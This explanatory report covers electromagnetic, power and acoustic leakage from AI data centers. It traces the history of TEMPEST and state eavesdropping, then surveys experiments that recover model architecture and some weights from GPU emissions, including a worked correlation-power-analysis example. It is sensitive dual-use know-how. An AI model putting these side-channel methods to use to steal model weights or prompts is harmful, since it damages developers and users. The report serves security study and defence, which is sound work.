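# Electromagnetic, power and acoustic leakage from AI data centers, and protection against it

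## What is emanation security, and what in an AI data center gives off signals?

Emanation security is the practice of preventing compromising emanations from reaching an adversary in usable form. Electronic equipment emits radio energy, heat and noise while it runs, and it also disturbs its own power supply. Some of these by-products vary with the data inside the machine and can disclose it. The official US definition, in NIST's glossary entry *compromising emanations*, is "unintentional signals that, if intercepted and analyzed, would disclose the information" in the equipment.

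TEMPEST is the US government's cover name for the study and control of these signals, and for the standards that came out of that work. The subject began with cipher machines. According to *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), a Bell Laboratories researcher noticed during the Second World War that an oscilloscope across the lab spiked each time a military cipher device stepped, and that the spikes revealed the message. Such signals could travel half a mile or more through the air, and a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, lists seven recognised routes: radio, conduction, magnetic fields, power-line modulation, sound, ground vibration and light.

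Academic cryptographers began studying such signals in the 1990s, at first to extract keys from small devices such as smart cards (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*). Academics use the term "side channel" for a physical by-product of computing from which an observer can infer secrets. A "trace" is a recording of that by-product during one run of a computation.

The four classic defences are almost as old as the discovery. Bell's engineers proposed shielding (a metal enclosure around the machine), filtering (components that remove stray signals from power and data lines) and masking (enough other signals to hide the revealing one). They built a shielded and filtered version, but the enclosure trapped heat and made maintenance harder, and the Army's Signal Corps rejected it. The Corps instead told commanders to use the fourth defence, distance, by controlling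 a zone about 100 feet across. A later rule required signals intelligence sites to either control 200 feet in every direction or run at least ten teletypes at once, unless they obtained a waiver. According to NSA's history, the 200 feet was arbitrary, chosen as the largest zone most stations could reasonably control. Such a zone is now called inspectable space, the volume around equipment within which an adversary could not collect signals without being noticed or removed.

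### From the chip to the grid connection

An AI data center is a much larger emitter than a cipher machine, with more equipment packed together. A current building block is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack holding 72 GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) and 36 conventional processors. NVIDIA counts about 40,000 of these GPUs in a 100-megawatt site. That is about 550 racks, and 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site.

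The signals start with a chip's transistors, which switch at each tick of a clock and draw a pulse of current. *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (2026), a study of ordinary multicore processors, locates the resulting radio emission near the chip's power rail, at the clock frequency. A loop that repeats every *T* seconds adds weaker peaks on either side, at multiples of 1/*T* from the clock frequency, so a one-microsecond loop on a 2 GHz chip has its nearest peaks 1 MHz above and below 2 GHz. Memory has its own clocks and radiates in the same way.

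Most of this radiation reveals nothing. Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015) note in *FASE* that modern systems emit at thousands of frequencies, of which only a few grow stronger or weaker with processor or memory activity. Those few matter because the signals that travel furthest are strong, periodic ones that this activity happens to modulate.

Voltage regulators are a common source of such signals. A GPU runs at under 1 volt and draws hundreds or thousands of amperes, so the last voltage conversion has to happen right beside it. Lee, Wojda and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (2026). One converter takes the rack's 48 volts down to about 12, and a bank of regulators with bulky coils takes 12 volts down to what the chip needs. The regulators switch on and off at a steady rate, typically hundreds of thousands to millions of times a second,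 and radiate at that frequency. When the processor works harder, they pass more current and radiate more strongly, so the strength of the signal follows the processor's busy and idle periods. The changing current also makes coils and capacitors vibrate, sometimes producing an audible sound called coil whine.

Within the rack, thick metal bars distribute the 48-volt supply. At 100 kilowatts they carry over 2,000 amperes, and this current produces a magnetic field that rises and falls with the load. Copper cables link the GPUs, and any copper cable carrying high-speed data can act as an antenna or couple its signal into a neighbouring wire. Optical fibre, the usual choice for longer links, does not radiate at radio frequencies, but the electronics at its ends do.

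Grid power arrives at perhaps 35,000 volts and passes through a transformer, an uninterruptible power supply with batteries, and distribution units. Overhead busways then carry it as alternating current at 415 or 480 volts to the racks, where power shelves convert it to the 48 volts. Wires and the magnetic fields inside transformers couple each stage to the next, so a change in load at the chip can show up on the power line outside the building. NSA used the term power-line modulation for this effect in rotor machines, whose supply voltage varied with the number of rotors turning. The AI equivalent is far larger. During training, thousands of GPUs compute and then exchange data in near-perfect unison, and NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* reports that one rack's power swings from roughly 30% to 100% of full power and back within milliseconds. Not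 all of that swing reaches the grid. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) explains that converters, batteries and cooling equipment reshape it on the way. NVIDIA also now puts capacitors in the rack to smooth the steepest changes.

The power path is changing. NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* outlines a move to 800-volt direct current, first through separate power racks, then from 2027 through units that feed whole rows with up to 2 megawatts, and eventually through direct conversion from the grid supply. There would then be fewer conversion stages between the chips and the outside line, so filters designed for today's halls may not suit future ones.

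Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. In the Vera Rubin rack, water that enters at 45°C carries the heat away, and pumps move the water to coolers that can release the heat into outdoor air. The noise from the pumps and cooler fans rises and falls with the load, after a delay. The rack still makes fan noise despite its liquid cooling, since Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists variable-speed fans. IEEE's overview *Tempest / Data Security* classifies fan noise as a low-bandwidth channel that can still reveal patterns of computation.

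Identical machines running in the same hall partly mask one another's signals, much as ten teletypes did. This should hide the data on any one GPU better than it hides the activity of the whole site, because the machines' signals rise and fall together during a training run and so add up, while unrelated signals would blur together.

### Passive leakage, implants and beams, covert channels

All the leakage described so far is passive. Nobody has modified the equipment or tampered with its software, and the attacker only listens and cannot control what leaks. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes this as an unintentional one-way channel from device to eavesdropper.

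NIST defines an implant as an added device or a modification meant to intercept information-bearing emanations. States have hidden listening hardware in embassies for decades. A retro-reflector is an implant with little or no power of its own. It modulates a radio beam that the attacker sends from outside, and the reflection carries the data. A beam can also extract data without an implant. Slow signals radiate poorly from short wires, so many never escape on their own. In *Injected and Leaked*, researchers aim a radio carrier at the device, and imperfections in its circuits imprint the slow signal on the carrier, which radiates well.

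In a covert channel, malicious software or hardware sends data out on purpose. *RAMBO* (2024), for example, describes a program that writes to memory in bursts, which make the memory emit radio energy. The sender and receiver agree in advance that a burst stands for a one and a pause for a zero.

News reports and security plans often group passive collection, implants, beams and covert channels together, although they require different things of an attacker. Passive collection requires a good receiver in the right place. An implant requires access to the building or the supply chain, and a beam is a transmission that defenders can detect. A covert channel requires the attacker to already have code running next to the secret data, and uses radio only to get that data out. A metal enclosure weakens the radio path in every case. Neither checking hardware for tampering nor keeping malicious code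 out of the software reduces passive leakage.

### Decibels, distance and the two fields

Engineers state the loss of a signal, its attenuation, in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB is a tenfold cut in power, so 20 dB leaves a hundredth and 40 dB a ten-thousandth. In open space a radiated signal spreads out and its power falls with the square of the distance. Going from distance $d_1$ to $d_2$ therefore costs

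$$L = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{d_2}{d_1}\right)\ \text{dB}.$$

Moving a receiver from 1 m to 10 m away weakens the signal it picks up by 20 dB, and moving it from 1 m to 100 m weakens the signal by 40 dB. Each doubling of distance adds only 6 dB of loss, so moving from 100 m to 200 m reduces the signal by no more than moving from 1 m to 2 m. A shield that provides 40 dB of attenuation weakens the signal as much as a hundredfold increase in distance.

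The rule holds in the far field, the region where an antenna receives radiated waves. The near field is closer to the source, where researchers hold a probe almost against the chip. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula for the boundary, $2D^2/\lambda$, where $D$ is the largest dimension of the source and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. For a 2 m tall rack radiating as a whole at 1 GHz (a wavelength of 30 cm), the boundary would be at about 27 m. For sources much smaller than the wavelength, the usual boundary is $\lambda/2\pi$, which is 5 cm for a chip at 1 GHz but nearly 50 m for a voltage regulator at 1 MHz. Well inside that boundary, the field of a small current loop falls with the cube of distance, or 60 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. This is why *Path Loss Prediction for Electromagnetic Side-Channel Signals* (Zajic, Prvulovic and Chu, 2017)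 fits one model to the near field and another to the far field. Neither model covers a signal that leaves along a cable or a pipe.

Whether an attacker succeeds depends on noise as well as attenuation. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* treats separating the signal from noise as the hard part of reading a modern screen at a distance. Averaging *N* traces of the same computation improves the signal-to-noise ratio by $10 \log_{10} N$ dB, so 10,000 traces gain 40 dB, which offsets the entire loss from moving from 1 m to 100 m away. This works only if the computation repeats exactly and the attacker can align the traces.

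### What there is to steal

The secrets in a GPU hall differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred billion. The largest is the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. RAND (2024) put the weights of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow. A model with 10 trillion weights, a size NVIDIA uses in its performance estimates, takes 5 terabytes at four bits per weight. The table compares this with the sizes of the other secrets and gives the time a covert channel would need to send each one at an assumed 1,000 bits per second. The sizes are rough, and the times do not apply to passive leakage, where the attacker cannot choose what the equipment emits.

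| Secret | Rough size | Time at 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 5 terabytes | about 1,300 years |
| Training methods (code and notes) | a megabyte or more | over 2 hours |
| Architecture (the model's layout) | a few kilobytes | under a minute |
| One 500-word prompt or answer | 3 kilobytes | about 25 seconds |
| Encryption key | 128 to 256 bits | a quarter of a second or less |
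| The fact that training is under way | a few bits | almost none |

Small secrets can matter as much as large ones. A decryption key may unlock the weights for someone who has already copied them in encrypted form. RAND points out that a model's architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorize and leave with. A rival government can judge how fast a company is moving from when its training runs start and end, and signals from a power line or cooling plant could reveal those times.

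Weights are harder to get than cipher keys, and not only because of their size. In a simulation that gave the attacker noise-free measurements, Qaiss and colleagues recovered a complete key for AES, the standard cipher, from fewer than ten traces. Even simple neural networks could take more than 150,000 traces, and recovering the exact weights of a full model under realistic conditions remains an open problem.

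How much protection against leakage is justified depends on who is trying to get the information. RAND grades security for model weights on a five-level scale, according to the attackers each level should stop. A system at SL4 can probably thwart most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations. A system at SL5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND considered that level out of reach in 2024.

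## What have states been shown to collect from emanations and implants?

State intelligence services have collected stray signals for more than a century. In the First World War, the German army used valve amplifiers to listen to British, French and Russian field telephones across the front lines (Kuhn, 2002, *Electromagnetic eavesdropping on computers*). The telephones ran on a single wire, with the earth completing the circuit, so some of the current spread through the soil to the German side.

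### From the wartime mixer to the Moscow embassy

When Bell Laboratories reported the spikes that compromised its cipher device, the 131-B2 mixer, the Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit them in the field and asked for proof. The mixer could combine each letter of a message with a letter from a random key tape, a method that is mathematically unbreakable if operators use each tape only once. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the road from a working cipher centre, and recorded its signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the plain text, a speed that NSA says analysts have rarely equalled since.

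After the war the people involved went home, the Army dispersed or destroyed the files, and the problem was forgotten. In 1951 the CIA was experimenting with the same mixer and read plain text a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Filters stopped the leak along the wires, but the mixer still radiated through the air. Both episodes were American tests of American equipment, so they show that an enemy could have read the traffic but not whether any did.

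In 1945 Soviet schoolchildren gave the American ambassador in Moscow a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It hung in his study and hid a microphone that had no battery or wires. A thin membrane formed part of a small metal cavity attached to an antenna. When Soviet operators aimed a radio beam of the right frequency at the house, the cavity resonated. Speech in the room moved the membrane, which shifted the resonance, so the reflected beam carried the conversation. With the beam off, the device emitted no signal for a sweep to detect. American technicians found it in September 1952, after nearly seven years according to Crypto Museum, by staging a search in which Ambassador George Kennan dictated an old dispatch aloud so that the listeners would switch on the beam. The seal collected speech rather than the output of a machine, but the retro-reflectors described below descend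 from its design.

Britain used emanations to spy on foreign embassies. Most public information about these operations comes from *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright, a scientist at the security service MI5, which the British government fought in court. In operation ENGULF in 1956, the year of the Suez crisis, MI5 placed a microphone near the Hagelin cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy in London. It picked up the clicks of the machine's wheels as a clerk reset them. The clicks revealed some of the settings, which left far fewer combinations for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to try. In operation STOCKADE, from 1960 to 1963, MI5 and GCHQ read the French embassy's telegraph traffic. Alongside the enciphered traffic, the embassy's cable carried a faint high-frequency signal, which was the plain text leaking through the cipher machine onto the line. Britain was trying to join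 the European Economic Community at the time, and France vetoed its application.

Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* also lists RAFTER (1958), which MI5 used to locate Soviet agents in Britain who were listening to radio instructions from home. It detected the weak radiation from the oscillator that every radio receiver of the period contained, and collected no messages. Wright is not always a reliable witness. He wrote that the Americans did not know how the Great Seal device worked until he solved it for them, but FBI files released in 2014 and 2015 show that they understood it in 1952 and could copy it. Crypto Museum thinks they probably never told him.

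NSA, studying acoustic collection as a defender, also found that the microphone generally had to be in the same room as the machine. Even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording. Directional microphones with a clear line to the machine were the exception and worked at hundreds of feet. Soundproofing tiles helped the attacker by removing echoes. Worryingly, an ordinary microphone, probably planted to overhear conversation, could record a cipher machine well enough for analysts to exploit the recording. American staff had found such microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

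One of two partly unexplained finds from the 1960s was made in Japan in 1962. An officer at a small intelligence post was walking the 200-foot zone around his cipher centre when he noticed an antenna under the eaves of a government-controlled hospital, perhaps 100 feet away. Its wires ran through a cinderblock wall. The antenna was gone by the next day. Another antenna, on the hospital's roof among television antennas aimed at Tokyo, pointed at the cipher centre. Nobody has said publicly what it collected.

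In 1964 the Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy and a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area, with a wire leading away from it. The embassy already had two shielded rooms for cipher work, and NSA reported that, in its best judgment, the machines inside had been safe. But the British embassy's Rockex cipher machines leaked both sound and radio signals, which Soviet services used to read the embassy's encrypted telegrams.

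### Project Gunman

The best-documented Soviet operation targeted office typewriters rather than cipher machines. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA-published history based on internal reports and interviews, gives the fullest account. In 1983 the United States learned that an allied government had found an advanced Soviet bug in equipment at its own embassy. NSA proposed replacing all the electronic equipment in the American embassy in Moscow and bringing the old equipment home to examine. President Reagan approved the plan, Project Gunman, in February 1984. Embassy staff heard only that they were getting an upgrade. That spring NSA's team brought in about 10 tons of new equipment and took out 11 tons of old, carrying much of it by hand on the stairs because the Soviets had switched off power to the lift.

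The returned equipment included 44 IBM Selectric typewriters. A Selectric prints with a ball that carries all the characters. Each keystroke moves a combination of small metal arms, called bails, which determines how far the ball turns and tilts. Each character therefore has its own combination of bail movements, which amounts to a binary code.

The implant read this code. Soviet technicians had swapped six bails for non-magnetic copies with a strong magnet in each tip. They had also replaced the metal support bar that ran the length of the machine with one that looked solid but held magnetic sensors, electronics and a transmitter. As the typist worked, the sensors registered which magnets had moved, and the electronics reduced the pattern to a four-bit number. After eight characters, the transmitter sent the batch in one short burst at 30, 60 or 90 MHz to a nearby listening post, using part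 of the typewriter's mechanism as the antenna.

Four bits can distinguish only 16 patterns, fewer than the letters of the alphabet, so the intercepted text was ambiguous. NSA's analysts concluded that the Soviets had probably resolved the ambiguity using the likelihood of different letters. Spaces, tabs, backspaces and hyphens did not move the ball, so the implant did not register them.

NSA found 16 of these implants, 13 in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. The first arrived in October 1976, so accounts usually say the operation lasted eight years, but for most of that time only a few were in place. Moscow had four of the machines by the end of 1977. Five more came in February 1982 and the last four in January 1984, months before the discovery. The design went through five versions, some running on batteries and others on mains power.

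American security teams had swept the embassy throughout. Maneki attributes their failure partly to equipment, much of it from the 1950s, and partly to a design that anticipated their methods:

- The bursts were so short that they ended before an older spectrum analyser could register them, and they came at irregular intervals set by the typist's speed.
- The operators could switch the implants off by remote control when an inspection team was at work.
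- The transmissions sat in the same band as local television stations, whose much stronger signals hid them.
- Filters removed the harmonics that a nonlinear detector, a device for finding hidden electronics, searches for.

In 1978 the inspectors found an antenna in the embassy chimney but never worked out its purpose. The same year a technician examined typewriters and X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor, because he assumed that any modification would involve the power supply. The implants of that period ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged.

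In the United States, about 25 people could dismantle each item, inspect it and compare its X-rays with those of a standard unit. Many of the searchers expected to find a bug in cipher equipment. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone in a trailer noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits packed inside the support bar. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether this was a bug, since some typewriters had memory circuits, but the location of the circuits convinced them that it was. The change to mains power had saved the Soviets from replacing batteries, but it also added the coil that led to the implant's discovery.

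The FBI could not establish who had used the 16 typewriters or where the machines had been, because the State Department destroyed its inventory records every two years. As a result, nobody knows how much of what the Soviets read was secret. The FBI concluded that Soviet intelligence had most likely installed the devices while Soviet customs held the typewriters. Engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install each one. There was no sign that any American had helped.

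### Retro-reflectors and screens

In December 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published a catalogue of NSA surveillance equipment, with entries dating from 2008 and 2009. Several describe retro-reflectors that apply the principle of the Great Seal bug to computers. RAGEMASTER, priced at $30, fits inside the thick plastic lump on a monitor cable and connects to the wire that carries the red part of the picture. When an operator aims a radar beam at the cable, the reflection carries that signal, and a processor uses it to rebuild the screen image. SURLYSPAWN does the same for keystrokes, and LOUDAUTO for speech in a room. The catalogue's portable radar, the CTX4000, works between 1 and 2 GHz and can transmit up to a kilowatt with an external amplifier. The entries list capabilities and prices but do not name targets or report what anyone recovered.

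A screen can sometimes be read from its radio emissions, without an implant. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that an ordinary television set, with a directional antenna, an amplifier and a little added circuitry, could display the contents of a computer monitor. He estimated the possible range at several hundred metres. A monitor redraws the same picture dozens of times a second, which gives a receiver many copies to average. Digital cables are harder to read because their encoding spreads the signal over a wider band and complicates the relation between a pixel's brightness and the radio emission. In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network, largely on simulated signals, to reconstruct the screen image from an HDMI cable's emissions. It cut the share of wrongly read characters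 by more than 60 percentage points compared with earlier software.

### Small secrets and close access

Most of these operations collected small amounts of information, such as telegraph text, cipher settings and keystrokes. In Gunman, someone typing 60 words a minute on a bugged typewriter would have struck about five letters a second, which the implant would have encoded in 20 bits. Even if typists had used all 16 machines day and night for eight years, the Soviets would have collected about 10 gigabytes, or 1/500 of a 5-terabyte set of model weights.

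The spies collected text because the secrets were text, not because of a physical limit. The CTX4000 can handle a signal 45 MHz wide, and with good reception a channel of that width might carry 100 megabits a second, enough to move 5 terabytes in about five days. A $30 reflector could not send model weights this way, because it has no memory and can only pass on whatever is on its wire, and links between GPUs run far too fast for such a channel. An implant that could store the data and send it more slowly would be a much larger device, and would need its own power and a position where the unencrypted weights pass. Even Gunman's 20 bits a second would be ample for a key or a prompt.

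Most of these operations depended on close access. The Great Seal device, ENGULF, Gunman and the catalogue's retro-reflectors all required someone to get hardware into the building. STOCKADE required access only to the cable outside. RAFTER and the German listening posts needed no access, but RAFTER revealed only that a receiver was switched on. Range depended heavily on the machine. NSA considered ordinary teletypewriters hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet through the air, while American field testers read the Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter, at up to 3,200 feet. No public case shows a state recovering data through the air, without an implant, from a modern processor inside a large building.

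Public cases are a biased sample, because somebody may eventually find an implant, but a receiver in a rented room across the street leaves nothing in the target's equipment. Intelligence services also have little reason to publish methods that still work. When NSA released its history of TEMPEST, it removed the text under the headings "Seismics" and "Flooding". Passive collection did continue after the teletype era. A 2010 list of NSA collection methods, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014), includes sensors for magnetic emanations and a way to collect from laser printers without an implant.

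The Soviet government also took inconvenient precautions, which suggests that it considered the threat more than theoretical. Soviet interference standards from 1954 were stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters produced less interference. The government later forbade its own staff to type classified material on electric typewriters.

These points give good reason to think that passive collection is more common than the public record suggests. They are weaker evidence about AI hardware, because the unpublished cases must include failures as well as successes, and most known targets were slow machines that handled one character at a time, often in a city where the attacker controlled the streets, the customs office and the electricity.

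### The threat in 2026

Jaikaran and Benson (2026) take a similar view of present-day risk in *Background on TEMPEST*, the most recent official assessment open to the public. They wrote it in January from unclassified and declassified material for the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, at the request of Senator Ron Wyden. They report that the equipment for detecting emanations is easy to acquire, but that less is known about how much skill an attack takes or how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real conditions. In their view, ordinary hacking succeeds so often that attackers need indirect collection only in the most unusual circumstances. They add that a foreign intelligence service might still prefer it against some targets, because an attacker who only listens need not risk detection by planting malware or a sensor. That advantage was limited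 in the historical cases, where collectors usually did have to plant something or work from close by.

The memorandum covers data centers only briefly. It describes the move to cloud computing as an accidental defence, because many machines running at once mask one another's emanations and the buildings are hardened and set apart from their surroundings. Jaikaran and Benson offer no measurements to support this, and masking does little to hide a synchronised training run.

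They found no sign that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had reviewed any agency's TEMPEST protection since 1986. In March 2026 Wyden and Representative Shontel Brown asked the office to investigate whether the government and makers of consumer electronics have adequate defences, according to *Brown, Wyden Urge Federal Watchdog to Investigate an Unmonitored Surveillance Technique* (2026), a release from Brown's office.

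## What have experiments recovered from the electromagnetic emissions of GPUs?

Researchers can determine the number, type and size of a neural network's layers by recording the radio signals of the GPU that runs it from several metres away. Weights are much harder to recover. The attacks that recovered them from GPUs used a probe almost touching the chip or its circuit board. The best result from further away covers three weights in a model with about a billion weights, at one metre and under favourable assumptions. No published experiment appears to have recovered weights from the emissions of a data-center GPU such as NVIDIA's A100 or H100.

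### How correlation power analysis finds a weight

Most attacks on weights use correlation power analysis, a statistical method that cryptographers developed to extract keys. Despite its name, it works on radio emissions as well as on power draw.

A layer of a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. The chip does this in steps and keeps the running total in a register, a small store next to the arithmetic circuits. After step $j$ the total is

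$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the input and $w_j$ is the weight. When the new total overwrites the old one, some of the register's bits flip between 0 and 1, and each flip draws a small pulse of current. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, applied the method to GPUs in these steps:

1. Record traces while the device processes many different inputs, all of which the attacker knows.
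2. Guess a value for the weight. For each input, calculate the new total and count the bits that would flip.
3. Correlate these predicted counts with the signal measured at the moment of the overwrite.
4. Repeat for every possible value, keep the one with the highest correlation, and use it to work out the next weight.

Suppose a weight must be 3, 5 or 7 and the register starts at zero. With an input of 9, a weight of 5 gives 45, or 101101 in binary, so four bits flip. The table shows the predictions for four inputs next to invented, slightly noisy measurements.

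| Known input | Measured signal | Flips if the weight is 3 | Flips if it is 5 | Flips if it is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Correlation with the measurements | | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The attacker keeps 5. Four traces are enough here only because the noise is so small. On a real GPU, thousands of other circuits switch at the same time, and the correlation for the right guess, $\rho$, can be 0.01 or less. By a common rule of thumb, an attacker needs about $28/\rho^2$ traces, which is about 280,000 when $\rho$ is 0.01.

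Researchers measure success by the "key rank", the number of wrong guesses that score higher than the right one. The attack has found the weight when the rank is 0. A real attacker, who doesn't know the right weight, cannot calculate the rank and has to trust the top guess or check it another way.

### From microcontrollers to GPUs

The first targets were microcontrollers, the simple chips in wearables and cameras. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) recovered a neural network's number of layers and neurons, activation functions (the non-linear step after each layer) and weights from a microcontroller. These chips do roughly one operation at a time, so little else disturbs the signal, which makes weights easier to recover. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) measured the power draw of a microcontroller running a network of 67 weights at 7.37 MHz, and recovered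 one complete 32-bit weight with 99% success from 171 traces. This required first recording 50,000 traces on the same board, with known weights, to learn how it leaked.

Early work on GPUs recovered only the structure of the neural network. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor within millimetres of a graphics card's power cable. The GPU works through a network one operation at a time and idles briefly between operations, which makes the current drop sharply. A neural network trained on such recordings labelled the operations with about 97% accuracy and got the complete sequence right for 40 of 64 test networks. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the amount of data, but numerical values had no visible effect. TPUXtract, a 2024 study from North Carolina State University, recovered similar details from Google's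 Edge TPU, an AI chip for small devices.

BarraCUDA was the first attack to extract weights from a GPU. It targeted two small NVIDIA boards for robots and cameras, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The researchers removed the heatsinks and cooled the chips with a fan. They found that the most convenient place for the probe was between capacitors beside the chip, where the supply current leaks information about the computation.

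On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a real image-recognition network. Some parameters took up to 20 million traces. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that recording about 15 million traces took ten days, or 17 traces per second. Once the traces were aligned, the analysis took about six minutes per weight. At that rate, a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although the work can easily be divided among many machines.

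### What leaks easily

A neural network's structure leaks through slow changes in memory traffic. Each type of layer reads and writes memory in its own pattern, and this traffic strengthens and weakens the radiation from the memory clock. In *CLAIRVOYANCE*, Liang, Zhan and colleagues (2022) picked up this radiation at 1.7 GHz from an RTX 2080 gaming card 2 metres away, and then through an office wall made of drywall. The card varies its clock frequency to meet interference rules, which spreads the signal over a wider band. Liang and colleagues measured this variation on a card of the same type and reversed its effect on the signal.

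They could then recognise many of the layers by eye. They could also work out the size of each layer from the length of its segment. For example, doubling the number of filters in one layer from 64 to 128 lengthened its segment from about 27,500 samples to 52,800. They state that the method cannot recover weights.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues automated this attack and extended its range in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (2026). They trained a neural network mainly on records of memory activity, which a GPU's own monitoring software can supply in bulk, and then on a smaller set of radio recordings. They tested it on 260 networks it had not been trained on, running on five models of gaming card. At one metre, it identified the type of layer for 97.6% of the signal and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. At five metres, the figures were 86.7% and 81.7% on the card tested at that distance,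 but at seven metres the accuracy for layer types fell to 42.3%. The receiver fitted in a backpack and worked through a concrete wall. Recordings averaged about 0.12 seconds.

The method works best on designs like those in its training data. When Xiao and colleagues trained it on one generation of card and tested it on another, it identified layer types with an average accuracy of 70.5%. It also cannot identify layer types or settings that were missing from its training data. A frontier developer's most valuable architectural secrets are likely to be the unusual ones, so an attacker would learn least about them.

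A GPU's emissions can also reveal how much text a language model is generating. Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes one pass through the whole model. In *Kraken*, published in March 2026, Horvath and colleagues recorded the emissions of an RTX 4090 gaming card running a language model and could count the generated tokens by looking at the signal. They could also see the effect of batch size, the number of inputs processed together, because larger batches made each pass longer.

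The content of the text also leaks, though less readily. Using 50,000 recordings, Horvath and colleagues found a clear statistical difference between those of a fixed input and those of random inputs. This shows that the signal depends on the input, but not that anyone could read a prompt from it. A user's prompt normally runs only once, so an attacker has no repeated recordings to average. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes attempts to recover both prompts and output on small devices.

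### Kraken: weights, up close and from a metre away

BarraCUDA attacked the older general-purpose cores of GPUs, but most AI arithmetic on modern GPUs runs on Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Kraken is the first published attack to extract weights from Tensor Cores.

For the near-field experiment, Horvath and colleagues placed a probe directly above the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano. They photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, to find the parts that do the arithmetic. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer image network.

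Kraken improved on BarraCUDA by predicting more of the signal. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, that work in step. Within one Tensor Core instruction, each weight is multiplied by 16 different inputs at once. BarraCUDA predicted the bit flips for a single thread and treated the rest as noise, while Kraken adds up the predicted flips for all 16. The same weight is multiplied by further inputs later in the trace, so Horvath and colleagues also combined several of these moments. With three combined, one weight reached rank 0 after just over 10,000 traces.

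The typical reduction in traces is less clear, because the Kraken paper gives two averages in the same passage, 300,000 and 100,000. It contrasts them with the millions that BarraCUDA required, but the millions apply mainly to the older Jetson Nano. On the Orin Nano, BarraCUDA reported an average of 300,000 and a maximum of 3 million, so the average improvement on the same board is threefold at best. Kraken's target was harder to attack, though, since the Tensor Cores do more in parallel and Horvath and colleagues ran the chip at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz.

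Both attacks on this board also relied on choosing the inputs. Each result in the register could depend on four 8-bit weights, which gives about 4.3 billion combinations to test. Kraken set three of the four inputs to zero, so that only one weight affected the result, leaving 256 possibilities.

In the far-field experiment, Horvath and colleagues targeted Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model from Meta, running on an RTX 4090. They placed the antenna 100 cm from the chip, with glass in between, and tuned the receiver to 2,565 MHz, a standard clock frequency of the card's processor. They averaged 500 traces for each of 4,000 different inputs, for a total of 2 million traces.

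They targeted one weight in each of three matrices (large tables of weights) in the model's first layer. They assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each target in the same sum, and limited the guesses to the 5,106 values that the format allows within the range of the layer's weights. The correct value ranked first among the guesses for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

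This is good evidence that the emissions leak information about the weights. If the rankings were random, the right value would reach the top twelve about once in 425 attempts. But an attacker would have got only one of the three weights right, even if given the other seven. Results were also better with 1 million traces taken at 25 cm without glass than with 2 million taken at 100 cm with glass.

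Horvath and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and write that exploiting the leakage "is not yet practical". They point out that some thieves would need only a small part of a model. Developers often adapt an open model with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Anyone can download the original weights, so the thief needs to recover only the additional ones. This does not help a thief steal a frontier model whose developer has kept all of the weights secret.

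### Why weights are so much harder than structure

Recovering a model's weights requires much faster sampling than recovering its structure. Xiao and colleagues reduced their recordings to 10,000 samples per second and could still identify the layers. BarraCUDA needed at least 5 billion samples per second to detect any leakage of weights, because a weight affects the signal for only a few clock cycles.

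A model's structure shows up in the signal from the memory clock, which radiates strongly. Horvath and colleagues expected the weights to show up better in the signal from the processor's own clock, because the arithmetic takes place close to it, but on the RTX 4090 that clock's signal was much weaker. An attacker who wants the weights from a distance therefore has to find a smaller effect in a weaker signal.

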